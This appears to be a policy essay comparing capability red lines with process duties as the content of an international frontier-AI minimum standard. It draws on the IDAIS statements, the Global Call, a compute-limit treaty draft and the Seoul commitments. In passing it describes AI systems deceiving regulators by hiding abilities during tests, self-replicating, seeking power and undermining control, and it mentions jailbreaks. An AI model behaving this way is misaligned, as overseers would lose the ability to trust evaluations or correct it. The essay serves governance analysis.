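# Capability Red Lines and Process Duties as the Content of an International Minimum Standard for Frontier AI

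## What an international floor is and the two kinds of content proposed for it

An international floor for frontier AI is a minimum standard that every participating state agrees to apply to its frontier developers, meaning the companies or public bodies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. A state may ask more of its developers than the floor requires. Many governments and researchers want some kind of floor but disagree about what it should contain.

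One camp wants to prohibit certain actions by AI systems, and certain uses of them, whatever the benefits. These prohibitions are usually called red lines. AI scientists called for them in 2024 in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and the signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines did so in 2025. The other camp wants procedures that require developers to test a model before releasing it, publish an account of how they manage its risks, and report serious incidents. A group of companies promised some of this at the Seoul AI summit in 2024.

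Heads of government have recently taken up the question. On 16 September 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned against a "race to the bottom on AI safety", as AsiaOne reported in *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026). Five days later, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement with 22 signatories, including the leaders of Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore. The statement leans towards procedures. It calls for testing before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents, but names no capability that a model must not have.

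### Whom a floor would bind, and why anyone wants one

Treaties bind states, not companies, so a floor would reach developers in two steps. States would first make promises to each other, and each state would then make domestic law to carry them out. The first article of the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) follows this structure. Each party agrees not to develop superintelligence and to prohibit and prevent anyone else from doing so within its borders and jurisdiction. Few proposals for a floor are nearly as strict, but even a modest duty to publish a document would involve the same two steps.

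IDAIS also proposes a way to put pressure on reluctant states. Domestic regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements, and a country's access to global markets would depend on whether its rules met them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a gentler approach, in which an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would write common standards to align national rules. Companies might welcome this because one set of rules costs less to follow than several.

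The burden would fall very unevenly. The United States and China build most of the leading models (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*), so most of the states that might join a floor have no frontier developer to regulate. They can instead offer access to their markets and promise not to host developers trying to avoid the rules.

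That promise matters because of regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move to avoid strict rules. United Nations University's *AI Governance Arbitrage* compares it to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast, under another ruler. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) warns of "regulatory havens", where AI developers might relocate because safety standards are weakest. Even if no developer moves, a government that fears losing its AI industry may loosen its rules, and its neighbours may follow. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, list this competitive pressure among the reasons researchers give for preferring international agreements to domestic rules. The others are that AI harms cross borders and that checking compliance takes cooperation because the supply chain for AI hardware is global.

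How much a floor would add depends on whether strict rules in one large market spread to others by themselves, and the literature that Schwab and colleagues review is split. One view is that they don't, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, giving Europe a full risk assessment and other markets a page or two. The other view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and that tailoring a model to each market costs enough that developers sell the European version everywhere. If so, strict rules in a large market already achieve some of what a floor would. But this effect would not help much with a ban on release, because a developer barred from selling a model in one country can still sell it in another, and a pathogen made with its help could still reach the country that banned it.

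### Red lines and process duties

Red lines come in three kinds. A use red line prohibits something that people may do with an AI system, such as mass surveillance. A capability red line prohibits developing or releasing a system that is able to do a named thing, or that does it. An outcome red line prohibits a result in the world, however it comes about, such as the escape of a system that copies itself from computer to computer. Schwab and colleagues use much the same division and link each kind to a means of enforcement. According to them, capability prohibitions call for tests before release, use prohibitions call for policing people's conduct, and outcome prohibitions rely on incident reports and liability after the fact.

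Other writers use only two categories, unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviours. World Economic Forum (2025) gives the example of an AI agent that must not spy through webcams, even when spying would help with a user's legitimate request. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, gives an example with higher stakes: a system must, by design, refuse all requests for help with biological weapons. The essay proposes that developers be required to prove this before deployment.

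Capability red lines include bans on behaviour and bans on ability, and the difference can decide whether a developer is in breach. For example, a model might have the ability to explain how to culture a dangerous virus but have been trained to refuse. Its developer would already be in breach of a ban on the ability, but would breach a ban on the behaviour only once somebody tricked the model into answering (a "jailbreak").

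A process duty is an obligation to carry out a procedure, without itself setting what result is acceptable. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, summarises minimum safety standards that are mostly of this type, such as assessing a model's risks, letting outside experts examine it, monitoring it after release and repeating the assessment when new information comes in. Critics have noticed that a developer can follow such procedures without making its model safe. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that no existing American law requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks.

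The two types are connected by thresholds, which are stated levels of capability or risk at which a further duty or a prohibition begins to apply. Anderljung and colleagues also want shared guidelines under which the assessed risk determines how a developer may deploy a model. At the highest level of risk, the developer may not deploy the model at all, so the procedure works much like a red line.

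Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the debate within national governments as a choice between regulating AI models and regulating their uses. The distinction between capability red lines and process duties does not closely match that choice, because red lines and most process duties for frontier developers both regulate models.

### One risk, written four ways

Weapons uplift is the extra ability an AI system gives a person to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The differences between these rules are clearest in biology, where a state worried about uplift could write any of them.

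| Rule | Whom it binds | When a breach occurs | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use red line:** nobody may use an AI system to make a pathogen weapon | Anyone with access to a system | When a person uses the system for that purpose | Chat records, laboratory materials, evidence of intent |
| **Capability red line:** no developer may release a model that gives more than a stated uplift | The developer | On release, even if nobody ever misuses the model | A test result above the stated level |
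| **Outcome red line:** no AI-assisted pathogen attack may happen | Whoever the rule makes answerable: user, developer or state | When the attack does its harm | The harm itself, plus evidence that AI help contributed to it |
| **Process duty:** a developer must test for uplift before release and report the result | The developer | When it releases without testing, or fails to report truthfully | Missing or false records |

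The use ban is the most familiar and probably adds the least, because making a pathogen weapon is already a crime in many countries, whether or not AI is used. The World Economic Forum notes that rules on use typically work through penalties after the violation. That may be adequate for fraud, but it is too late for a pandemic.

The release ban acts earlier, but someone has to set a numerical threshold for it. In an invented example, a trial gives 100 novices a model and another 100 only the internet, then asks both groups to do a harmless stand-in for the dangerous laboratory work. Two succeed without the model and 12 succeed with it, so the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a factor of six. A rule against an uplift of more than five percentage points would ban this model, but a rule against a tenfold increase would allow it. Phrases such as "meaningful uplift" do not settle whether the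 model is banned. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds such phrases common in existing thresholds and describes them as too loose for consistent enforcement.

In work that Scholefield and colleagues discuss, the researcher Luca Righetti suggests a trial of this general kind as evidence that would persuade policymakers. Cheaper tests prove less, and they are better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that cannot answer hard questions about biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer them may still be no use to a novice in a laboratory. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. An ambiguous result means release if the regulator must show that a model is dangerous, but it keeps the model off the market if the developer must show that it is safe, as other proposals in the same review would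 require.

The outcome ban needs no test and directly prohibits the harm people want to avoid, but causation is hard to prove. After an attack, investigators would have to work out what the AI system contributed and what the attackers could have managed alone. Jackson and colleagues report that experts already find it hard to attribute incidents to AI systems rather than to the people using them. The rule must also specify who is responsible for the harm. Holding the attacker responsible achieves little if the attacker is dead or has no money, which leaves the developer or the state.

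The testing duty is the easiest to check, since an inspector can ask for the report, and also the easiest to satisfy. The developer whose model took novices from two successes to 12 complies by running the trial and filing the result, even if it then releases the model. The duty also does not guarantee a good trial. Jackson and colleagues observe that the EU AI Act, California's frontier AI law and the Seoul commitments all call for risk assessments but largely leave the method open.

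Lawmakers outside the United States and China have so far leaned heavily towards bans on use. In the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of 20 jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues counted 127 prohibitions touching general-purpose AI: 90 on a use, 24 on a capability and 13 on an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions sit in binding law, against a fifth of the capability prohibitions. None of the 127 defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect, so the release ban in the table, with its stated uplift, would be something new in all of these places. (The count leaves out defence and national security rules, where some weapons provisions may sit.)

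The same researchers found that governments had already addressed one real risk, loss of human control over AI, in four different ways. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates forbid systems to hurt or deceive people autonomously. New South Wales looks for limits on self-replication and a working kill switch, India wants human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice includes a duty not to proceed. No two of these use the same threshold or trigger.

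### Two older distinctions

International law already distinguishes obligations of result, which require a state to achieve a particular outcome, from obligations of conduct, which require it to make a proper effort. In its 2007 ruling on the Srebrenica massacre, the International Court of Justice treated the duty to prevent genocide as an obligation of conduct. A state breaches that duty if it manifestly fails to take the measures within its power, but the fact that genocide occurred is not enough to establish a breach.

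Red lines don't correspond neatly to obligations of result, or process duties to obligations of conduct, because a floor has two layers: the duties a treaty places on states and the duties in national rules. A treaty clause requiring states to "prevent" AI-assisted pathogen attacks sounds like an obligation of result, but a court might well read it like the duty to prevent genocide and ask only whether the state tried hard enough. A clause requiring states to pass a testing law by a fixed date concerns only procedure, but it is an obligation of result for the state, which must have the law in place by that date. The distinction also blurs in national rules. Schwab and colleagues found that what look like prohibitions in Japan and Taiwan mostly prescribe steps against a harm, and a person who takes those steps has complied even if the harm follows.

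The other distinction comes from the study of regulation. A performance rule sets a result that a firm must achieve, such as keeping chimney emissions below a limit, and lets the firm decide how. In a 2003 article, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer contrasted this with what they called management-based regulation, which requires a firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow the plan. Under food safety rules of this kind, for example, a processor has to find the points where contamination could get in and decide how to guard each one. They thought the approach suited industries whose firms differ widely and whose results are hard for a regulator to measure.

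A cap on uplift is a performance rule. A duty to write and follow a safety framework is the nearest thing in AI to management-based regulation. In a safety framework, a developer publishes the risks it tests for, its thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches one. Frontier AI seems to meet at least one condition for management-based regulation, that outcomes are hard to measure, which helps explain why regulators choose to require plans. Whether such rules change what firms do is a separate empirical question.

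### What would count as broader agreement

Claims that states accept one kind of content more readily than the other are hard to assess without a definite measure. One measure is how many states accept an agreement. A second is whether the United States and China are among them, because a long list of states can still leave out the countries where the models come from. Chatham House, the London policy institute, thinks both have reasons to avoid anything enforceable, since the United States can regulate its own companies at home if it wants to, and China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

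Those two measures capture breadth. Legal force and the specificity of the obligation are better indicators of depth, which is how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would do anyway. Legal force and specificity need separate scores because an instrument often has one without the other. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the provisions they mapped are in binding law, and that three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. The careful definitions are usually in guidance and strategy papers. Even a binding and specific rule can be shallow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American state bills with rules abroad, observes that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirror what the industry already does.

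On these measures, the September statement that the President of the Republic of Finland published does well on the number of signatories, who come from 20 countries and the European Commission, though not from the United States or China. The statement has no legal force and is specific only in places. It calls for mandatory testing without naming a test or a pass mark, and it invites UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards and enable verification.

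## The case for prohibiting outcomes and capabilities

The best-known list of capability red lines comes from the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing in March 2024. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin began the series in 2023.

### The five Beijing lines

The IDAIS statement opens with a ban on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and "assistance". The ban also covers systems that can build new ones of similar or greater ability without meeting those conditions. Because human assistance is required as well as approval, a model that designed its successor alone would cross the line even if its developer had approved the project.

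The red line on power seeking prohibits systems from taking actions that unduly increase their power and influence. The weapons line prohibits systems that substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or that violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. Those conventions bind states, so the second part presumably means helping someone do what the conventions forbid. The cyberattack line prohibits systems that can, on their own, carry out an attack that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

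The red line on deception protects the other four by prohibiting any system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how able or likely it is to cross them. If a model can recognise a test and hide what it knows, regulators cannot rely on a good result.

Most of the red lines the scientists proposed prohibit abilities. A model that could launch a damaging cyberattack would cross a line even if it never launched one. The line on power seeking is an exception, because it covers only what a system does. From the start, the scientists paired the prohibitions with procedures. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and developers would have to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines. Developers and public funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

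IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 24 signatories. They include the Turing Award winners Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Two came from Chinese developers: Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind signed. The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the hosts' own account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

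Yi Zeng, one of the signatories, has since criticised the list in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, written with Guan and colleagues. The paper supports red lines but calls the Beijing five "somewhat ad hoc", with no theory to explain why they belong together. It proposes rating a risk by how badly it hurts the people it reaches, what share of humanity it reaches and how long recovery takes. An existential risk scores the maximum on all three. A cyberattack that causes "serious financial losses" would fall well short of that.

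### From Beijing to London

The scientists met again in Venice in September 2024 to work out how to enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) keeps the prohibitions and adds a system of checks. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system is safe, and states could require independent experts to approve it before any further training or release. The signatories, who this time included Sam Bowman of Anthropic, also wanted outside audits, monitoring after release and incident reporting.

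The *Special Edition* from Beijing-based Concordia AI reports that the scientists' next statement, issued in Shanghai in July 2025, asked for "global verifiable behavioral red lines". A model could have a dangerous ability and still comply with behavioural lines, so this is a retreat from the 2024 wording, though it gives inspectors something more definite to look for. The tone was also more urgent, because the signatories thought some existing systems had already shown both the ability and the inclination to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

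The group met in London in April 2026, and the Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) at Tsinghua University published the resulting statement in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories ask governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability that trigger testing and delayed release, and to put those thresholds in a "legal compact" instead of relying on promises. They add that the delays need not be permanent. The statement does not use the words "red line".

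The London meeting dealt with criminals and terrorists misusing AI, so its statement doesn't withdraw the earlier lines on replication or deception. But the statement is hard to reconcile with the Beijing line on cyberattacks. The scientists write that frontier systems can already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, which comes close to the ability they wanted to prohibit two years earlier. Once such models exist, banning the ability means withdrawing them. The London signatories instead asked for identity checks and early access for defenders.

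### The Global Call

The largest campaign for red lines, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, began on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, a policy non-profit, run the campaign. The call warns of dangers including engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and AI that humans can no longer control. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines and have them in operation, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

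More than 200 prominent people signed the call at its launch. By July 2026 the total had passed 300, and more than 90 organisations had also signed. The signatories include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Unlike the Beijing statement, the call attracted senior people at American developers, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company.

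The text names no red line. The organisers offer examples on a separate page of questions and answers, where they explain that the campaign endorses none in particular and that scientists and diplomats should settle the definitions together. By July 2026 there were ten examples, up from eight at the launch. Six are use red lines:

- giving AI authority over nuclear launches
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control
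- mass surveillance and social scoring
- AI that passes itself off as human
- sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of children
- superhuman persuasion aimed at large populations

The other four concern the systems themselves. They cover the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, AI help with weapons of mass destruction, replication or major self-improvement without human authorisation, and any system that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it. These four are the most relevant to an international minimum standard for frontier developers, since several of the examples about use would bind armies and governments. The organisers want a treaty based on a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent body to oversee it.

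The campaign held six workshops in five countries over six months, and its organisers say the same six subjects came up independently each time: weapons uplift, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The workshops were not fully independent, since one campaign convened them all. But manipulation and children's safety were not among the examples given at the launch, so participants were probably doing more than repeating the organisers' list. The report on one of the workshops, The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), has seven headings, including human rights and AI control of critical infrastructure, which are not among the six subjects. Even people who agree that cyberattacks belong on the list may disagree about which systems to ban.

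The campaign has won attention, but governments have not reached the agreement it asked for. Its organisers had hoped that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 would define red lines. In the consultations beforehand, most groups ranked safety first, but governments gave top priority to getting help with building their own AI capacity, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In September, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). On 23 November, just over five weeks before the campaign's deadline, António Guterres was still asking states to develop a framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He described mostly procedural measures,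 including independent evaluation of powerful systems and openness about serious incidents and near misses.

The deadline was perhaps never realistic. By the end of 2026, the organisers themselves planned to have only a UN resolution or a joint ministerial statement opening negotiations, which is a long way from a treaty in operation.

### Harms that nobody can undo

The first argument for red lines is that some harms can't be undone, so penalties come too late for a pandemic or an escaped self-copying system. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* concludes that the law must rule out behaviour that could cause such harm before release, with the burden of proof on the developer. Concordia AI reached a similar conclusion in 2024, arguing that because nobody knows whether the near future of AI will be very good or very bad, governments should apply the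 precautionary principle and agree on which risks are intolerable.

The premise is sound for a few of the red lines. Copies of a system scattered over thousands of computers may be impossible to recall, and so may a model whose weights anyone can download. The premise is much weaker for AI that poses as a human, because impersonation mostly does damage of a kind that courts already deal with. It therefore supports a shorter list than the campaign's ten examples.

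Irreversibility also supports acting early more clearly than it supports prohibition. The London signatories cite the irreversibility of releasing model weights as a reason for testing and delay. Justifying a ban requires a further premise, either that no test could give enough confidence or that no benefit could justify the remaining risk. Many supporters of red lines accept one of these premises about loss of control, but neither follows from irreversibility alone.

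### What rivals both fear

A prohibition would achieve little if only cautious countries accepted it, so the case also depends on a common interest between rivals, above all the United States and China. The campaign's organisers argue that even hostile governments want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders.

Chinese leaders' statements provide some evidence for this. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects them. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. One passage is about ensuring that mankind can press a stop button at critical moments. However, the words may not mean what Western researchers hope. In 2026 Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech at the World AI Conference. An analyst in DigiChina's *Forum* calls this Xi's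 first known mention of the risk but doubts that China's leaders worry about misaligned systems in the way safety researchers do. A party essay from the day before the speech suggests a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI.

The two governments also share a stronger interest in some red lines than in others. Neither wants a terrorist to build a pathogen weapon, and the London statement bases its appeal on that common threat. A red line on cyberattacks is harder to agree on, because a state may want the capability for its own intelligence services while denying it to everyone else.

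Even if rivals fully shared the same fear, they would still have reason to distrust each other. Each side does best if the other stops and it carries on, so both may continue towards an outcome that neither wants. Supporters of red lines propose verification as the answer, so their case depends on rivals accepting inspections.

### The lowest common denominator

The organisers claim that red lines are the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. Countries with different goals for AI might still agree on what it must never do, and a short list of prohibitions would leave each free to regulate everything else in its own way.

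The lowest common denominator consists of the prohibitions that every necessary party would accept. Suppose one state would ban mass surveillance and weapons uplift, a second would ban weapons uplift and autonomous replication, and a third would ban weapons uplift and AI that poses as a human. Only weapons uplift is on all three lists, so it goes into the treaty. But the three governments may define it differently, in which case the treaty gets the weakest version that any of them insists on. If one would ban any help beyond what a textbook offers, and another would ban only a complete working recipe, the rule they all accept would cover only the recipe.

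That is hard to reconcile with another part of the red-line position. The essay on the OECD's website holds that the level of safety should depend on what humanity needs to protect itself, regardless of what developers can achieve. A treaty built on overlap would set the level at what the least willing state will tolerate. The two levels could coincide if every government came to fear the same catastrophe equally, but that may not happen.

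The reasoning also lacks a comparison of states' agreement on bans with their agreement on procedures. Prohibitions are the *lowest* common denominator only if states agree more on bans. A government might accept a duty to report incidents and refuse every ban on the list. Only the record of what states have signed can show which has more agreement.

### Whether a clear line stays clear

Supporters also think a prohibition has a political advantage. A rule such as "No AI may copy itself without permission" is easy to remember and campaign for, and people will notice if a government weakens it, whereas few would notice a weaker testing standard.

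The Beijing wording gives reason for doubt. Four of the five lines contain a word that negotiators could stretch: "unduly" for power seeking, "substantially" for weapons, "serious" for cyberattacks and "consistently" for deception. A state that wanted a weaker treaty could leave the famous sentence alone and argue for a generous definition of "substantially" in a technical annex. The essay on the OECD's website tries to tighten the line on power seeking by defining it as an action that gives the system a "substantially greater capability" to achieve goals in future, which brings back the same adverb. Its authors expect replication to be easier to define, because copying is an identifiable act. (Whether tests can detect the ability to do it is a separate problem.)

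The Global Call provoked a dispute about what counts as a red line. In an online discussion after the launch, one critic wrote that the text amounted to asking for good AI governance by the end of 2026. The critic took a red line to be an identifiable threshold that triggers drastic action when someone crosses it, and thought the campaign's examples were merely bad things that AI might do. The critic then made up three more in the same style, including bans on AI that threatens many people's jobs and on AI that takes water from communities short of it. These would be terrible policies, but the call's definition doesn't exclude them. The critic also feared that people had signed with very different rules in mind and would quarrel when someone wrote the rules down.

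One of the organisers replied that the vagueness was deliberate. A specific line in the text would probably have ended the project, and even the core team could not agree on wording, since some versions seemed likely to do more harm than good. The organiser also denied that the call was empty. It names the risks, sets a date and asks for an international agreement with hard prohibitions, which is more than asking developers to run tests. A technical body could set the missing threshold and revise it later. The exact figure matters less than having one, and is somewhat arbitrary even in the aviation and nuclear industries, which work to limits such as a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe a year.

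The organiser is more persuasive on whether the call has any content, since many governments and companies would reject hard international prohibitions of any kind. But the critic is right about clarity, and the organiser concedes much of the point in reply. If naming one line would have made the campaign fail, specific lines are not easy to rally around. Hundreds of eminent people backed the idea of having lines, compared with 24 for the five lines written down in Beijing. A technical body that can revise an arbitrary number can also relax it out of public view.

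The organiser did offer sharper examples, taken from OpenAI's safety framework. One threshold is AI that can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. This has the trigger and drastic response the critic asked for, but it is a conditional pause. A red line in the strict sense would apply whatever safeguards the company put in place.

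### Who should set the limit

That threshold also illustrates why supporters want governments involved. OpenAI wrote it, would judge whether a model had reached it, and could change it. A company racing competitors has reason to set its limits just beyond what its next product can do. The Global Call would therefore hold all developers to shared thresholds.

This is probably the most persuasive premise, and some of the people it concerns seem to accept it, since senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic signed the call. But it doesn't specifically favour prohibitions, because a regulator could also take the decision away from companies by choosing the tests and pass marks. Independence from developers is also difficult in practice, because they know most about their models. Even the campaign's organisers treat company frameworks as a starting point and want to harmonise and strengthen the definitions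 in them.

The burden of proof has larger consequences. The essay on the OECD's website concludes that today's developers probably cannot prove that systems based on large language models will stay within a red line. Nobody can fully trace why such a model produces a given output, and people keep finding prompts that get past its safeguards. The essay accepts that developers who cannot prove safety must redesign their systems. If applied strictly, a short list of forbidden behaviours could therefore keep most of today's leading models off the market.

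### From forbidden behaviour to limits on development

More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). The most detailed plan for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025.

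They think that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make a system much smarter than humans safe. If so, a rule that lets developers build such a system and then test it comes too late, because the test itself could cause a disaster. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The draft restricts the computing power and research that developers need to build such a system, whereas a red line on behaviour applies to a system that already exists.

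The main limit is on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could legally train its equivalent again by the same method. The draft sets the ceiling low as a precaution, because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system.

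The coalition would enforce the limit by tracking AI chips and keeping large groups of them in monitored facilities. A group would count as large if it exceeded the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the banned level, but only about a week to reach the level that requires approval. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the approval requirement without inspectors noticing.

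The proposal acknowledges that better algorithms get more capability out of the same computing power, so a fixed ceiling on operations would allow steadily more powerful models. Its draft agreement therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors can locate chips and measure electricity use, but they would depend on interviews and whistleblowers to find banned research. The research ban is much more intrusive than what the Beijing scientists proposed, because it applies to people working on ideas as well as companies releasing products.

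The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, pressure other countries with sanctions, and disrupt forbidden projects if necessary. The paper estimates that an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. It acknowledges that the plan would sacrifice some benefits of AI and end the American lead, and that the political will for it does not exist. It also concedes that the plan opens some paths to authoritarian abuse, though it considers the risk lower than on the current course. Even this prohibition would be temporary, lasting until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which the paper says could take decades.

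## The case for process duties

Most supporters of process duties accept that AI could escape human control or help somebody build a weapon, but they doubt that governments can yet say exactly what to prohibit. They want developers to test, publish and report while the science improves.

Governments, developers and scholars hold versions of this view. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, holds one of the mildest. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It wants to work with industry on best practice that could later inform formal standards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes agreeing on safeguards now, learning from experience, and strengthening the rules as capabilities grow. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, wants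 countries to begin by sharing reports of AI incidents.

Many of these people disagree with the Beijing scientists more about the order of steps than about the final goal. Anderljung and colleagues, whose minimum standards are mostly procedures, doubt that self-regulation will be enough and think governments may have to license frontier developers. They also acknowledge that the white paper they summarise had co-authors at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and they call it healthy to suspect a bias towards those companies' interests. The suspicion applies more widely, because developers can often expect to help write the procedures they will follow. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are already exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers.

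### The promises made in Seoul

The best-known set of process duties is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 at the AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies agreed to them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI from China and two developers from the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*.

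*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies, contains voluntary commitments made by companies, not states. But the commitments are detailed enough to show what a minimum standard made only of procedures might look like. Suppose states turned the text's eight paragraphs into a treaty, added a duty to report incidents, and each passed a matching law.

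### A process-only floor, step by step

A developer would begin by publishing a safety framework. The Seoul companies promised frameworks "focused on severe risks" without listing the risks, so each company chooses its own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but another company could leave out manipulation. A developer would be in breach if it published nothing by the deadline or omitted a required part. It might have an excuse for publishing few details, though, because the Seoul companies may withhold those that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

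Within the framework, the developer sets the thresholds at which severe risks, in the Seoul wording, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The wording doesn't specify who decides what is intolerable. In practice the company does, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government "as appropriate". It must explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. For example, a developer might measure weapons uplift with a trial like the earlier one, with 100 novices in each group, and decide that a tenfold increase in successes would be intolerable. A regulator may think tenfold is much too high, but the developer is in breach only if it sets no threshold or doesn't explain its choice.

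In 2024 Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that researches frontier model safety, welcomed these thresholds as "red lines". They are looser than the Beijing lines because, under them, good enough safeguards make the risk tolerable again.

Next the developer tests the model. The Seoul companies promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, and to monitor how close a model is to a threshold. The companies choose the tests, how hard to try to draw out a dangerous ability, and whether anyone else takes part. Releasing an untested model or inventing the results would be a breach. A bad test is harder to punish because the commitments set no standard for test quality.

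If a model reaches a threshold, the developer must apply safeguards and may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. Suppose two novices succeed without the model and 24 succeed with it, a twelvefold increase. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests and repeats the trial. Eight now succeed, a fourfold increase, so the release can go ahead. If no safeguard brought the number below the threshold of 20, the developer would have to hold the model back, because the Seoul companies promised "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy such a model. This promise is the closest the commitments come to a prohibition. A developer that released the model anyway would break a rule about safety itself, although the developer would have set the limit.

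The companies that made the Seoul commitments did not promise to report serious incidents, so a minimum standard would have to take that duty from another source. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers 29 criteria for describing an incident. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that countries also share a scale of severity. An OpenAI official told Axios that the standards should cover incidents in testing as well as in the real world (Curi, 2026, *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*).

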